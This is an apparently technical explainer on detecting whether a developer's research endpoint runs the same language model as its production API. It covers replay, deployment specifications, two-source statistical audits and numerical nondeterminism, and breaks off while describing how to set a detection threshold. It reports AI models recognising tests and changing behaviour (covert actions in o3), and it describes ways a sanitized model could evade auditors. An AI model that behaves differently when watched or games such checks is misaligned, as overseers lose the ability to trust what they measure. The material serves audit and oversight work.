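# Checking that a white-box research endpoint runs the model a developer deploys

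## Research endpoints, production services and the suspicion of substitution

A research endpoint is a service that lets outsiders observe a language model's internal computations while the AI developer keeps the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. The researcher sends text over a network and receives the model's reply, along with some of the numbers the model computed while producing it. Ordinary customers use another service, the production API (application programming interface), or a chat product that runs on it, and usually see only text.

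Suppose an auditor spends a month at the research endpoint looking for signs that a model deceives its users, and finds nothing alarming. That finding applies only to the model behind that endpoint, and customers may be using a different one. Substitution means serving a different model from the one claimed, at either endpoint. The developer runs both services, which complicates the obvious way to look for substitution, comparing the two. Most published tests for substitution assume that the auditor holds a trusted copy of the model, which this auditor does not have.

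### From a prompt to a reply

When a model receives the prompt "The capital of France is", software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through its layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using that position and the ones before it, and these intermediate vectors are called activations.

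The vector that leaves the last layer at the word "is" is the final hidden state, *h*. The model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

*z* = *W h*

The result *z* holds the logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into log probabilities:

log *p*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the vocabulary held only "Paris", "the" and "Lyon", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the log probabilities would be −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, or probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The service then draws one token at random from this distribution, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened it, appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

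Each step in this chain loses information. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the log probabilities unchanged, so nobody can fully recover the logits from them. The sampled token carries far less information. Almost any competent model will answer "Paris", so an auditor who sees only that word learns almost nothing about which model produced it.

| Step in the chain | Research endpoint | Production API |
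|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | Visible | The customer's own text is visible; instructions that the developer adds may not be |
| Activations, layer by layer | Visible for the layers the developer exposes | Hidden |
| Final hidden state | Visible | Hidden |
| Unembedding matrix | Hidden, as part of the weights | Hidden |
| Logits | Visible | Hidden |
| Log probabilities | Computable from the logits | Sometimes visible, often only for the likeliest few tokens |
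| Sampled token | Visible | Visible, unless a filter blocks or changes the reply |

The two columns overlap mainly in the text, and an operation called replay makes that overlap useful. A model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once a text exists, the model can process all of it in a single pass and return logits and activations at every position. So the auditor can collect a 200-token reply from the production API, send the prompt and the reply together to the research endpoint, and read off the probability that the research model gave to each token the production model chose. The sum of the logarithms measures how likely the research model was to write that very reply:

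log *P*(reply | prompt) = Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* of the reply. If the production model regularly picks tokens that the research model thought very unlikely, something differs. It need not be the weights. The production service may have put hidden instructions in front of the customer's prompt, and a replay without them will give other numbers from the same model. Nor does the auditor have an outside standard to settle the matter, since the developer supplied both the reply and the logits used to judge it.

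### Why auditors want internals and developers keep the weights

An auditor with "black-box" access can only send a model prompts and read its replies, and so finds the failures that somebody thought to prompt for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that access to a model's workings allows stronger searches for inputs that break it, direct study of what it represents, and further training that brings out dormant abilities.

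The argument has since become more pressing, because models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), calls this evaluation awareness, meaning that a model tells testing apart from real use and changes its behaviour. Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that edited the written reasoning of the model o3 before it acted. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody can run this experiment through an ordinary API, because it does not let customers edit the model's reasoning partway through.

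Reading a model's reasoning is also not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of its model Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated the suspicion in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore asks for access to activations and for "steerable" endpoints, where an evaluator can suppress the internal representation of being tested and observe how the model then behaves. Apollo has a professional interest in wider access, but the figures come from Anthropic, which had full access to the model. They support the narrower claim that reading text alone misses some signs of evaluation awareness.

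Evaluation awareness and substitution look alike from outside, because in both cases customers see behaviour that the auditor did not. Activations help when one model behaves better under observation, but not when the developer serves customers a different model, because the activations come from whichever model the developer chose to expose.

Handing over the weights is risky because a developer cannot take back a leaked copy, and anyone who holds one can train the safeguards out of it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists weight theft, tampering and reverse engineering among the risks of deeper access. Even log probabilities reveal something about the model, because the logits come from a hidden state of limited width and a customer can work out that width from many replies. Charnock and colleagues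 favour structured access, in which evaluators use some of the deeper tools through an API without direct access to the weights. The developer can then log every query and close the account afterwards.

That same control makes it hard to check which model a remote endpoint runs, because the developer can change the model at any time. If the developer hands over the weights instead, the auditor's side of the comparison stays fixed from one query to the next, although the auditor could still have the wrong copy.

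### What access looks like in late 2026

Outside evaluators usually have much less access than a research endpoint would give them. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often restrict them to black-box queries and give them days rather than weeks; Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to the wording of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

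| Level | Model access | Information about the model | Matching phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: partial view of internals, such as log probabilities or some activations | Substantial | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes |

Definitions of "white-box" vary. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, reserve the term for full access to weights, architecture and training data. By their definition, an endpoint that returns activations and logits is grey-box. Apollo counts access to activations as white-box, and the phrase "white-box research endpoint" follows that looser usage. An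 auditor should therefore check which values the endpoint returns rather than rely on the label.

Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and with Google's support, Hurel and colleagues identified seven categories of security risk: model theft, capability reconstruction, model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose. All seven concern outside access that could harm the developer or let someone misuse the model. None covers the risk that the developer shows the evaluator the wrong model. Charnock and colleagues come closer to that risk when they complain that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive about models.

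Companies have meanwhile tried having independent evaluators work on site. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal. Apollo is to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce gets six weeks with "a handful" of models and their raw reasoning, and may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

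Of the four, Goodfire has the assignment most like work at a research endpoint, since its staff will analyse model internals. But according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, which is a fair reading of the published description.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, immediately objected to the pilot's scope. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over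 time.

In early December the dispute extended to Apollo's own assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had understood the assignment to cover "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen of OpenAI called that a mischaracterization of the initial access it had planned and said discussions were continuing, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Both sources are small outlets relaying public statements, and neither establishes who is right about the terms.

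An embedded evaluator examines the models and checkpoints (saved versions from training) that the developer makes available. For detecting substitution, the breadth of that access matters less than a way to check that the released models under study are the ones customers use, which the argument so far has left out. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused, which is useful, but its published list of terms includes no such check for the released models it studies on OpenAI's devices.

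### Cases in which the examined interface differed from the public one

The clearest precedent involves TikTok's research API rather than a language model. TikTok opened the API to European researchers in July 2023, after the EU's Digital Services Act required large platforms to give them data. In *TikTok's Research API: Problems Without Explanations* (2025), Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues took videos from data that users had donated and asked the API for the details of each. It returned nothing for one video in eight. The missing items included advertisements and TikTok's own official videos, and the researchers could find no reason for the gaps. They did not show that TikTok withheld anything deliberately, and the absence of its official videos looks more like poor engineering than concealment. The researchers could detect the gaps because the donated data had not come through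 the API.

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta near the top of the ranking, but Meta had deliberately used a different model from the one people could download. Its announcement disclosed that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. When LMArena tested the downloadable model, it ranked 32nd.

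Nobody disputes that Meta submitted a different model on purpose, but it is unclear whether it meant to mislead. The disclosure suggests that it did not, although the lack of prominence points the other way. Meta said that it routinely experiments with custom variants, and it denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. Outsiders could establish the difference between the models because Meta had published the weights of the released one, so anyone could run it and compare its replies with those on LMArena. An auditor of a closed model has no copy of the weights to use for such a comparison.

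A more recent case shows that the tested and deployed systems can differ even if the developer has not substituted another model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a general jailbreak within six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The system that customers received had different filters from the one the Institute had examined, though the weights may have been identical.

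### Accident, economy and concealment

None of these cases involves a developer who put a cleaned-up language model behind a white-box endpoint. The suspicion that a developer might do so is based on motive and opportunity. Such a substitution is also only one of three explanations for a mismatch between the endpoint and the deployed model, and an auditor who finds a mismatch should distinguish among them.

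The difference may be accidental. Separate teams may run the two services with different hardware, software, hidden instructions or numerical precision. One service may receive an update a week before the other. Outside testing has also long involved versions that customers never use. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent evaluations on early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Even an accidental difference can spoil an audit, because findings about one version may not hold for another.

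A developer may also substitute a model to save money. Production traffic is expensive and a research endpoint serves few people, so a developer could run the full model for researchers and a smaller or compressed one for customers, perhaps only at busy hours. Because the saving depends on volume, the cheaper model has to answer a large share of ordinary queries, so ordinary queries can reveal it. The developer's statement about what it serves would be false even if nobody intended to deceive the auditor.

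The remaining possibility is that the research endpoint runs a sanitized model, a variant altered to look better under audit than the deployed one. The production service may still run exactly the model that the developer advertises. The alteration can be narrow. A developer who wants to hide a tendency to deceive users in one kind of situation has no reason to change the model's answers about the capital of France, so the two models may agree on nearly everything an auditor asks. This developer also expects a comparison and can prepare for it, for example by serving the sanitized model on the production API too whenever a query seems to come from the auditor.

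A statistical test that compares outputs can detect a difference and estimate its size, but it cannot establish the developer's motive. A compressed production model and a lightly sanitized research model might produce discrepancies of the same size. To tell these cases apart, the auditor would need other evidence, such as deployment records or a pattern in the prompts that trigger the difference.

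## Stating the claim and the access terms before testing

A promise that the research endpoint runs "the same model" as the production API is too vague to test. "The same model" could mean the same product name, weights or behaviour, and a developer can change one of these while keeping another.

A model name can stay in use after the weights behind it change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since October 8, 2026, and that it disclosed the redirect in a changelog rather than in the model's responses. Other names have no fixed version by default. On other companies' clouds, Anthropic's coding tool uses "sonnet" and "opus" for whichever version is newest, unless the customer specifies one.

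Weights can also stay fixed while the service around them changes. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model ID, but warns in its documentation that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic may change and occasionally alter behaviour. Facchini measured a change in the behaviour of a dated version of an OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The experiment asked the model how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, with identical prompts, the extra investment for founders from elite universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. The cause is unknown. OpenAI says it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can change a model's output, but no document links such a change to this case.

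### Writing the deployment specification

The auditor and the developer therefore need a deployment specification, a written statement of what runs at each endpoint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a similar record for deployed systems, covering prompts, decoding settings, tools and safety layers, so that a reviewer can later reconstruct what was running. For a comparison of two endpoints, the specification must also state which differences are acceptable.

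| Item | What the developer states | Difference allowed between endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic hash, or short fingerprint, of the weight files | None |
| Numerical precision | The number format at each endpoint, such as 16-bit or 8-bit | Only between the listed formats |
| System prompt | The hidden instructions and the template around the customer's message | Yes, if the research endpoint can also run the production prompt |
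| Sampling settings | Temperature, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, reasoning mode | Yes, if the research endpoint can reproduce the production settings |
| Filters | Each filter, and whether it blocks or rewrites text | Yes, if the production API marks the replies a filter has changed |
| Routing | Every model that may answer under the name, and the rule for choosing | None for the requests that the claim covers |
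| Date range | Start and end dates, with a log of updates | None; both endpoints change together or testing stops |

Precision shows why the last column matters. A developer may honestly run 16-bit weights for researchers and 8-bit weights for customers if the specification lists both. The auditor can then decide whether findings about one are likely to hold for the other. Serving an unlisted 4-bit version is substitution, even though it came from the same original weights.

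The auditor needs the sampling settings to interpret the production text, even though they do not affect the logits in a replay, because the service applies them after computing the logits. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the second token has a probability of 11.7% at temperature 1 but only 1.8% at temperature 0.5. An auditor who assumed temperature 1 when production used 0.5 would see this token far less often than expected, and might wrongly conclude that the weights differ.

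If the service routes easy questions to a smaller model, "the production model" could refer to more than one model, so the claim has to specify which requests it covers. It also needs a date, because developers adjust settings between preview and release. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) records a model whose context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, grew from 1,048,576 to 1,310,720 tokens between the two.

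A completed claim might read: "From March 1 to March 31, weights with hash H served every text request to this model name, in 8-bit format, with system prompt P and temperature 1. The research endpoint ran the same weights in 16-bit format." The auditor cannot compute the hash of weights on someone else's server, so the hash does not yet prove which weights ran. But with the hash on record, the developer cannot explain a later mismatch by saying that "the same model" meant something looser.

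### Why the auditor needs a second source

Nothing the research endpoint returns can show what customers receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove a version of this for fairness audits in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*. In their setting, a company must give auditors a special interface, which they use to check whether its decisions treat two groups alike. The company can "fairwash" by answering auditors with a fairer model than the one its users get.

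Their first lemma states that an auditor who sees only this interface cannot detect any manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold. The company knows the auditor's questions and the measure of fairness. If its real model passes, the company answers honestly. If not, the company looks for a set of answers that would pass and returns those. If no such set exists, every company would fail on those questions, so the test is useless. Otherwise the auditor receives answers that a fair company could have given, and asking more questions does not help. The same reasoning applies to a research endpoint with a harmless model behind it.

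Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' solution, the Two-Source Audit Model, adds a trusted stream of observations of the deployed system that the company cannot tailor to the auditor. They mainly propose using the public user interface for this. Data from the trusted stream and the audit interface seldom correspond exactly. For instance, a hiring company's audit interface might have a gender field while its public form has only a name field. The auditor therefore uses a consistency proxy, a rule that predicts the matching audit interface record from a trusted stream observation. The rule makes some mistakes even when the company is honest, so the auditor tests whether predicted and actual records differ more often than those mistakes would explain.

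Suppose the auditor makes *N* cross-checks, an honest company would produce a mismatch with probability *q*, and the auditor accepts a false positive rate of α. The limit *I*₀ is the smallest whole number *n* for which

P(Binomial(*N*, *q*) ≤ *n*) ≥ 1 − α

and the auditor rejects the company's claim if the number of mismatches exceeds *I*₀. If the company has altered a share γ of the answers, the probability of a mismatch rises to

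*m* = γ(1 − *q*) + (1 − γ)*q*

The first term covers altered answers for which the proxy was right, and the second covers unaltered answers for which it was wrong. With yes-or-no decisions, an alteration and a proxy error cancel out. The power of the test, its chance of detecting the manipulation, is then

power = P(Binomial(*N*, *m*) > *I*₀)

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried the method in a simulation on UCI Adult, a set of census records often used in fairness research. Their production model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. It gave women positive results at 24% of the rate for men, below the compliance threshold of 80%. On the audit interface, the simulated company changed 32% of women's negative results to positive, which was enough to pass. The auditor's proxy inferred gender from the last letter of a first name with 94.2% accuracy.

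The auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks out of 750 total queries, and 100% of the time with about 340. The formula above predicts near-certain detection even with 127. Part of the gap is probably because the company altered answers only for women with negative results, so many cross-checks covered people whose answers it hadn't changed. Detection also depended on how the company cheated. When it flipped answers only for the women who had come closest to a positive result, the auditor caught it 37% of the time. A sanitized language model would probably resemble this harder case, since its developer has reason to change as few answers as possible.

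### When the outputs are text and the developer runs both sources

The public interface in the Two-Source Audit Model also belongs to the company under audit. It is a trusted stream only if the company does not recognise the auditor there and change its behaviour. A production API can serve the same purpose on the same condition, which is hard to guarantee.

A mismatch is harder to define for text, because two replies sampled from one model will usually differ in wording. The auditor therefore needs a comparison on which honest endpoints nearly always agree. One option is to have both endpoints always choose the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding, and compare the first twenty tokens. Honest endpoints will still disagree occasionally because of small numerical differences between machines. Each prompt should count as one check, however long the reply, because the binomial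 formula assumes that checks are independent and a single differing token may change the tokens that follow it.

If the auditor makes 100 such checks, knows that honest endpoints disagree on 2% of prompts, and rejects the claim after more than 5 mismatches, they would wrongly accuse an honest developer 1.5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 4 would raise that rate to 5.1%, just over the usual 5%. If the developer has altered the answers to 10% of the prompts, the mismatch probability becomes 0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.6%, and the auditor, using the limit of 5, detects the manipulation 98% of the time. If the developer has altered only 1% of the answers, the auditor detects it about 8% of the time with the same test.

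The test depends on the 2% honest mismatch rate, which the auditor may have no independent way to find. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' second lemma shows that a developer who supplies this figure can set it equal to the mismatch rate its manipulation will produce. In the example, the developer would say that honest endpoints disagree on 11.6% of prompts. The auditor would then raise the limit from 5 mismatches to 17, and the chance of detection would fall from 98% to 4%. Extra queries would not help, because the limit would rise with them.

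For that reason, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want the calibration to come from outside sources such as a national census. No outside source records how often a closed language model gives different outputs for the same input, and only the developer can run the model on different machines to find out. In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) objected on related grounds to letting providers of image classifiers verify their own services.

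*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes that a public body license training data and then check that developers deploy the models it has approved. The body would send secret, unusual inputs to the deployed model and compare the log probabilities with those of the approved one. The paper concedes that the body could do little if only the developer held the final weights. A research endpoint helps, because it at least gives the auditor logits to compare with the production service. But agreement would show only that the two behave alike on the tested prompts. Both could still be running something other than the weights named in the specification.

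### Testing against every authorised deployment

When the specification permits several configurations, an honest developer can fail a test calibrated on only one. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CertClaim* with coding agents, services in which a model reads, edits and runs code for a customer. They set up honest services running the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in nine configurations taken from its documentation and common practice. Three published tests rejected every service that ran the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

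Using a single reference caused the false accusations. When Lu and colleagues calibrated their own measurements on the default configuration alone, they wrongly accused the honest services in 68.6% of audits, compared with 1.4% when they calibrated on all nine configurations. Collecting more data made the single-reference test worse, because a larger sample increases its chance of detecting a permitted difference. Across six open-weight settings, its average false accusation rate on one set of measurements rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew from one batch of tasks to four.

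CertClaim includes the authorised deployments in the claim. Each deployment, called a cell, fixes the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the provider's hidden prompts and the number format. The auditor first runs the claimed model on coding tasks in every cell to learn how it normally behaves. The auditor then gives the suspect service new tasks of the same kind and scores several types of evidence, including the order in which the agent inspects, edits and tests files, the number of calls it makes, and its replies to separate probe questions.

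For each cell, the auditor mixes the scores from the audit with those recorded earlier and repeatedly splits them at random. If random splits seldom produce a difference as large as the real one, the service probably was not running in that cell. This calculation gives a p-value, where a small number counts against the cell. CertClaim combines the p-values within each cell *g*:

*p*(*g*) = min{1, (1 + *E*) × min(*p*₀(*g*), *p*₁(*g*), …, *p*_E(*g*))}

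Here *p*₀ comes from the agent's behaviour on the tasks, and the other *p*-values come from *E* sets of probes. The factor 1 + *E* corrects for having several chances to find a difference. The auditor rejects the claim only if *p*(*g*) is at most 5% in every cell. If the service is honest, *p*(*g*) for its own cell is above 5% at least 95% of the time, and the auditor then does not reject the claim.

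The order of these steps matters when a substitute resembles one cell in its behaviour and another in its answers to probes. Lu and colleagues served a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised configuration. A rule that matched each type of evidence to its own best-fitting cell detected the substitute in 66.7% of audits. CertClaim detected it in every audit because it required a single cell to fit all the evidence.

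CertClaim's false accusation rate was consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 combinations of claimed model, agent software and tasks. Its average AUC was 0.992, meaning it ranked a random substitute as more suspicious than a random honest service 99.2% of the time. None of the six earlier methods averaged above 0.77. CertClaim did worst on merged models, whose weights are a blend of the claimed model and a close relative, with an average AUC of 0.877. For the coding model Devstral, the main probe alone caught at most 8.3% of blends containing up to a quarter of Devstral's predecessor, and a lightly sanitized model could be just as close to the original.

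Two theoretical results from Lu and colleagues affect how to write the specification. First, adding deployments to the authorised list can only lower the best detection rate that any test with this guarantee can achieve. A developer with something to hide would therefore benefit from a long list, so the auditor should ask for evidence that customers use each listed deployment. Second, if the service sends each call to a substitute with probability ε, no such test can detect the substitution with a probability above α + 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ over *N* calls. If ε is 1% and the audit makes 100 calls, that limit is 68%.

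For closed models, Lu and colleagues calibrate on the original developer's own service, which makes sense when the suspect is a reseller. Here the suspect is the developer, so the auditor could instead calibrate every cell on the research endpoint and then test the production API against it. This would test whether the production service behaves like the research model in some authorised configuration, which is what the auditor needs to know. But the 5% guarantee holds only if the research endpoint serves each cell as described. A developer could make that endpoint erratic during calibration, so that almost any behaviour would later fall within the normal range. The auditor can partly check for this by replaying the same text many times, since the logits should barely change.

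### Terms for the access agreement

Ordinary customer terms do not give an auditor what these tests require. Facchini examined the documents of five developers and one hosting company and found that they promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. OpenAI and Mistral, the only two whose promises could be compared with what happened, each gave three months' notice instead of six. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, for example, appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. An auditor should therefore get the following into a signed agreement.

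1. The production API returns log probabilities, if only for the likeliest few tokens. The developer should offer them to a whole class of customers, because a feature enabled only for the auditor would reveal which queries to treat with care.

2. Both endpoints accept greedy decoding or a seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during sampling. Customers cannot take this for granted. In Facchini's experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature setting at all, and two Gemini models did not allow reasoning to be switched off.

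3. The developer supplies the exact prompt templates, including hidden instructions and the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's. If it wants to keep the instructions secret, the research endpoint can insert them itself, though the auditor then has to trust that it inserts the right ones.

4. The developer announces every change to an item in the specification before making it, at both endpoints, and keeps the old version available long enough to finish a test. Notice of retirement is not enough, since a new filter or router can invalidate a comparison while the model remains on sale. A version label on each response would help with record-keeping, but the developer writes the label. Facchini saw the behaviour of Claude Fable 5.1 shift within five weeks under an unchanged one, without being able to establish whether the service had changed or the model simply varied between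 runs.

5. The auditor may test through ordinary customer accounts that the developer cannot identify, and doing so does not breach the terms of service. Without these accounts the production API is not a trusted stream.

6. Both sides fix the comparison rule, the number of checks, the limit on mismatches and the procedure after a failure before the first query, while the auditor keeps the prompts secret. They should also agree how often the test will run. In the example above, an honest developer has a 1.5% chance of failing once, but about a 17% chance of failing at least once in twelve monthly tests. Lu and colleagues describe a cumulative version of their test that keeps the overall chance of a false accusation below a chosen level, however many rounds the auditor runs.

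## Measuring how far honest deployments differ

A developer can run the weights it claims at both endpoints and still return slightly different numbers for the same text. The auditor has to measure this variation before setting a limit on mismatches.

### Why one model gives different outputs

Computers store a model's numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits:

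(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

In the top line, 1004 rounds down to 1000, and the second 4 is lost the same way. In the bottom line, the two 4s are added first to make 8, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. The 16-bit format that many services use has roughly this precision, although chips usually add in a finer format and round at the end. A model does billions of additions for every token, and the rounding differences accumulate.

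*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how its kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the graphics chip (GPU), divide up the additions. With a large batch, each core of the GPU can add up whole rows of numbers, but with a small one, some kernels split a row among several cores to keep them busy and then combine the partial sums. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a customer can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines rejects the common explanation that results vary because the GPU's many cores may finish their work in a different order each time. On a single GPU, the same large matrix multiplication gave an identical result 1,000 times in a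 row.

A research endpoint has few users and a production API may have millions, so their batches will usually differ in size. An auditor who only repeats queries at the research endpoint will therefore probably underestimate how much the two endpoints' outputs differ when both run the same model.

Hardware and software add to the variation. Different GPU types use different kernels, and splitting a model across four GPUs changes the order of the additions again. Developers often mix hardware. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Mixture-of-experts models vary for another reason. They send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and some designs limit how many tokens an expert can take from one batch. Another customer's request can then affect which expert handles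 the auditor's token.

Most of these differences are tiny, but greedy decoding can magnify them. If the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different token. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they generate many tokens before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and change a model's accuracy.

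### How large the differences are

Thinking Machines sent the same input to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared outputs from several commercial services with outputs from local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Across 100 queries, again with greedy decoding, the outputs never matched exactly.

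The result from Cai and colleagues probably overstates the effect of rounding, since the services may also have formatted the prompts differently. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B and found that two used an older prompt template with an older system prompt. This likely explained much of those two services' divergence from the reference.

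Karvonen and colleagues also measured honest variation under controlled conditions. They ran three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts, varying the type and number of GPUs and the software (vLLM or Hugging Face). They then replayed each reply through a reference setup, vLLM on an H200 GPU. Their score, Token-DiFR, is zero when the reference would have picked the same token with the same random seed, and otherwise measures how far the service's token fell short of the reference's choice. For comparison, they also tested deliberate changes to 4-bit weights and to an 8-bit cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens less precisely.

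| Setup | Qwen3-30B-A3B: mean score | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 99th percentile | Llama 3.1 8B: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: same as reference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest: H200, model split four ways | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Honest: A100, model split four ways | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Honest: A100, model not split | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Honest: Hugging Face on H200 | 0.06 | 2.26 | 0.00 |
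| Changed: 8-bit cache | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Changed: 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.04 |

For Llama, every honest setup scores below both changed ones. This does not hold for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Moving to an A100 produced about as large a gap as the 8-bit cache, and the Hugging Face gap was three times as large on average. Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the architecture or the software was responsible. They left Hugging Face out of their main honest group because they considered the difference too large to call noise, and they say users must decide for themselves what counts as noise.

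Small differences per token also add up over a reply. Qwen3-8B agreed with its reference on about 99% of tokens in every honest setup. If tokens differed independently, 18% of twenty-token replies would contain a mismatch, as would 87% of 200-token replies. The earlier text-comparison example assumed that honest endpoints disagree on only 2% of twenty-token replies, which requires 99.9% agreement per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached that level only when the hardware and software matched the reference. If 18% of replies contained a mismatch, an honest developer would almost always fail a test that allows five mismatches in 100 replies.

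These rates come from sampling with a shared seed, so greedy decoding will give somewhat different rates. They are still a good reason to prefer replay to comparing whole replies, because an early difference in a replay does not affect the rest of the comparison.

Log probabilities vary too. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, and the log probability of each token fluctuated around a stable average. An auditor can average out this noise by sending more queries, but that won't remove a constant offset between two types of GPU.

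Engineers can remove much of the variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for the serving software SGLang, with a performance overhead of 34%, against 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. Few developers would accept that slowdown on all production traffic for an auditor's sake, but it is a more reasonable request for a research endpoint, which has much less traffic. Replaying the same request there would then return identical numbers, and any change would show that the developer had altered something. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that exact agreement requires the same model, software and device, so the production service would still differ from the endpoint if it ran on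 other chips.

### Setting the threshold

The auditor first calibrates each endpoint separately. They replay a fixed set of finished texts at the research endpoint, at different hours and on different days, and record how much the log probabilities vary. If the production API returns log probabilities, the auditor also sends it a fixed set of prompts repeatedly. These tests show how noisy each service is when nothing is supposed to be changing.

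The next step is to compare honest configurations. The developer runs the claimed weights in every configuration listed in the deployment specification, covering each GPU type, number format and version of the serving software. The auditor replays the replies at the research endpoint and scores them exactly as in the audit. Each batch of replies should be as large as those in the audit, because averages over 10,000 tokens vary much less than averages over 100.

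The auditor then pools the batch scores and chooses a false positive rate α. The threshold τ is the lowest score that at most a share α of honest batches exceed:

τ = min{*t* : share of honest batches with *S* > *t* is at most α}

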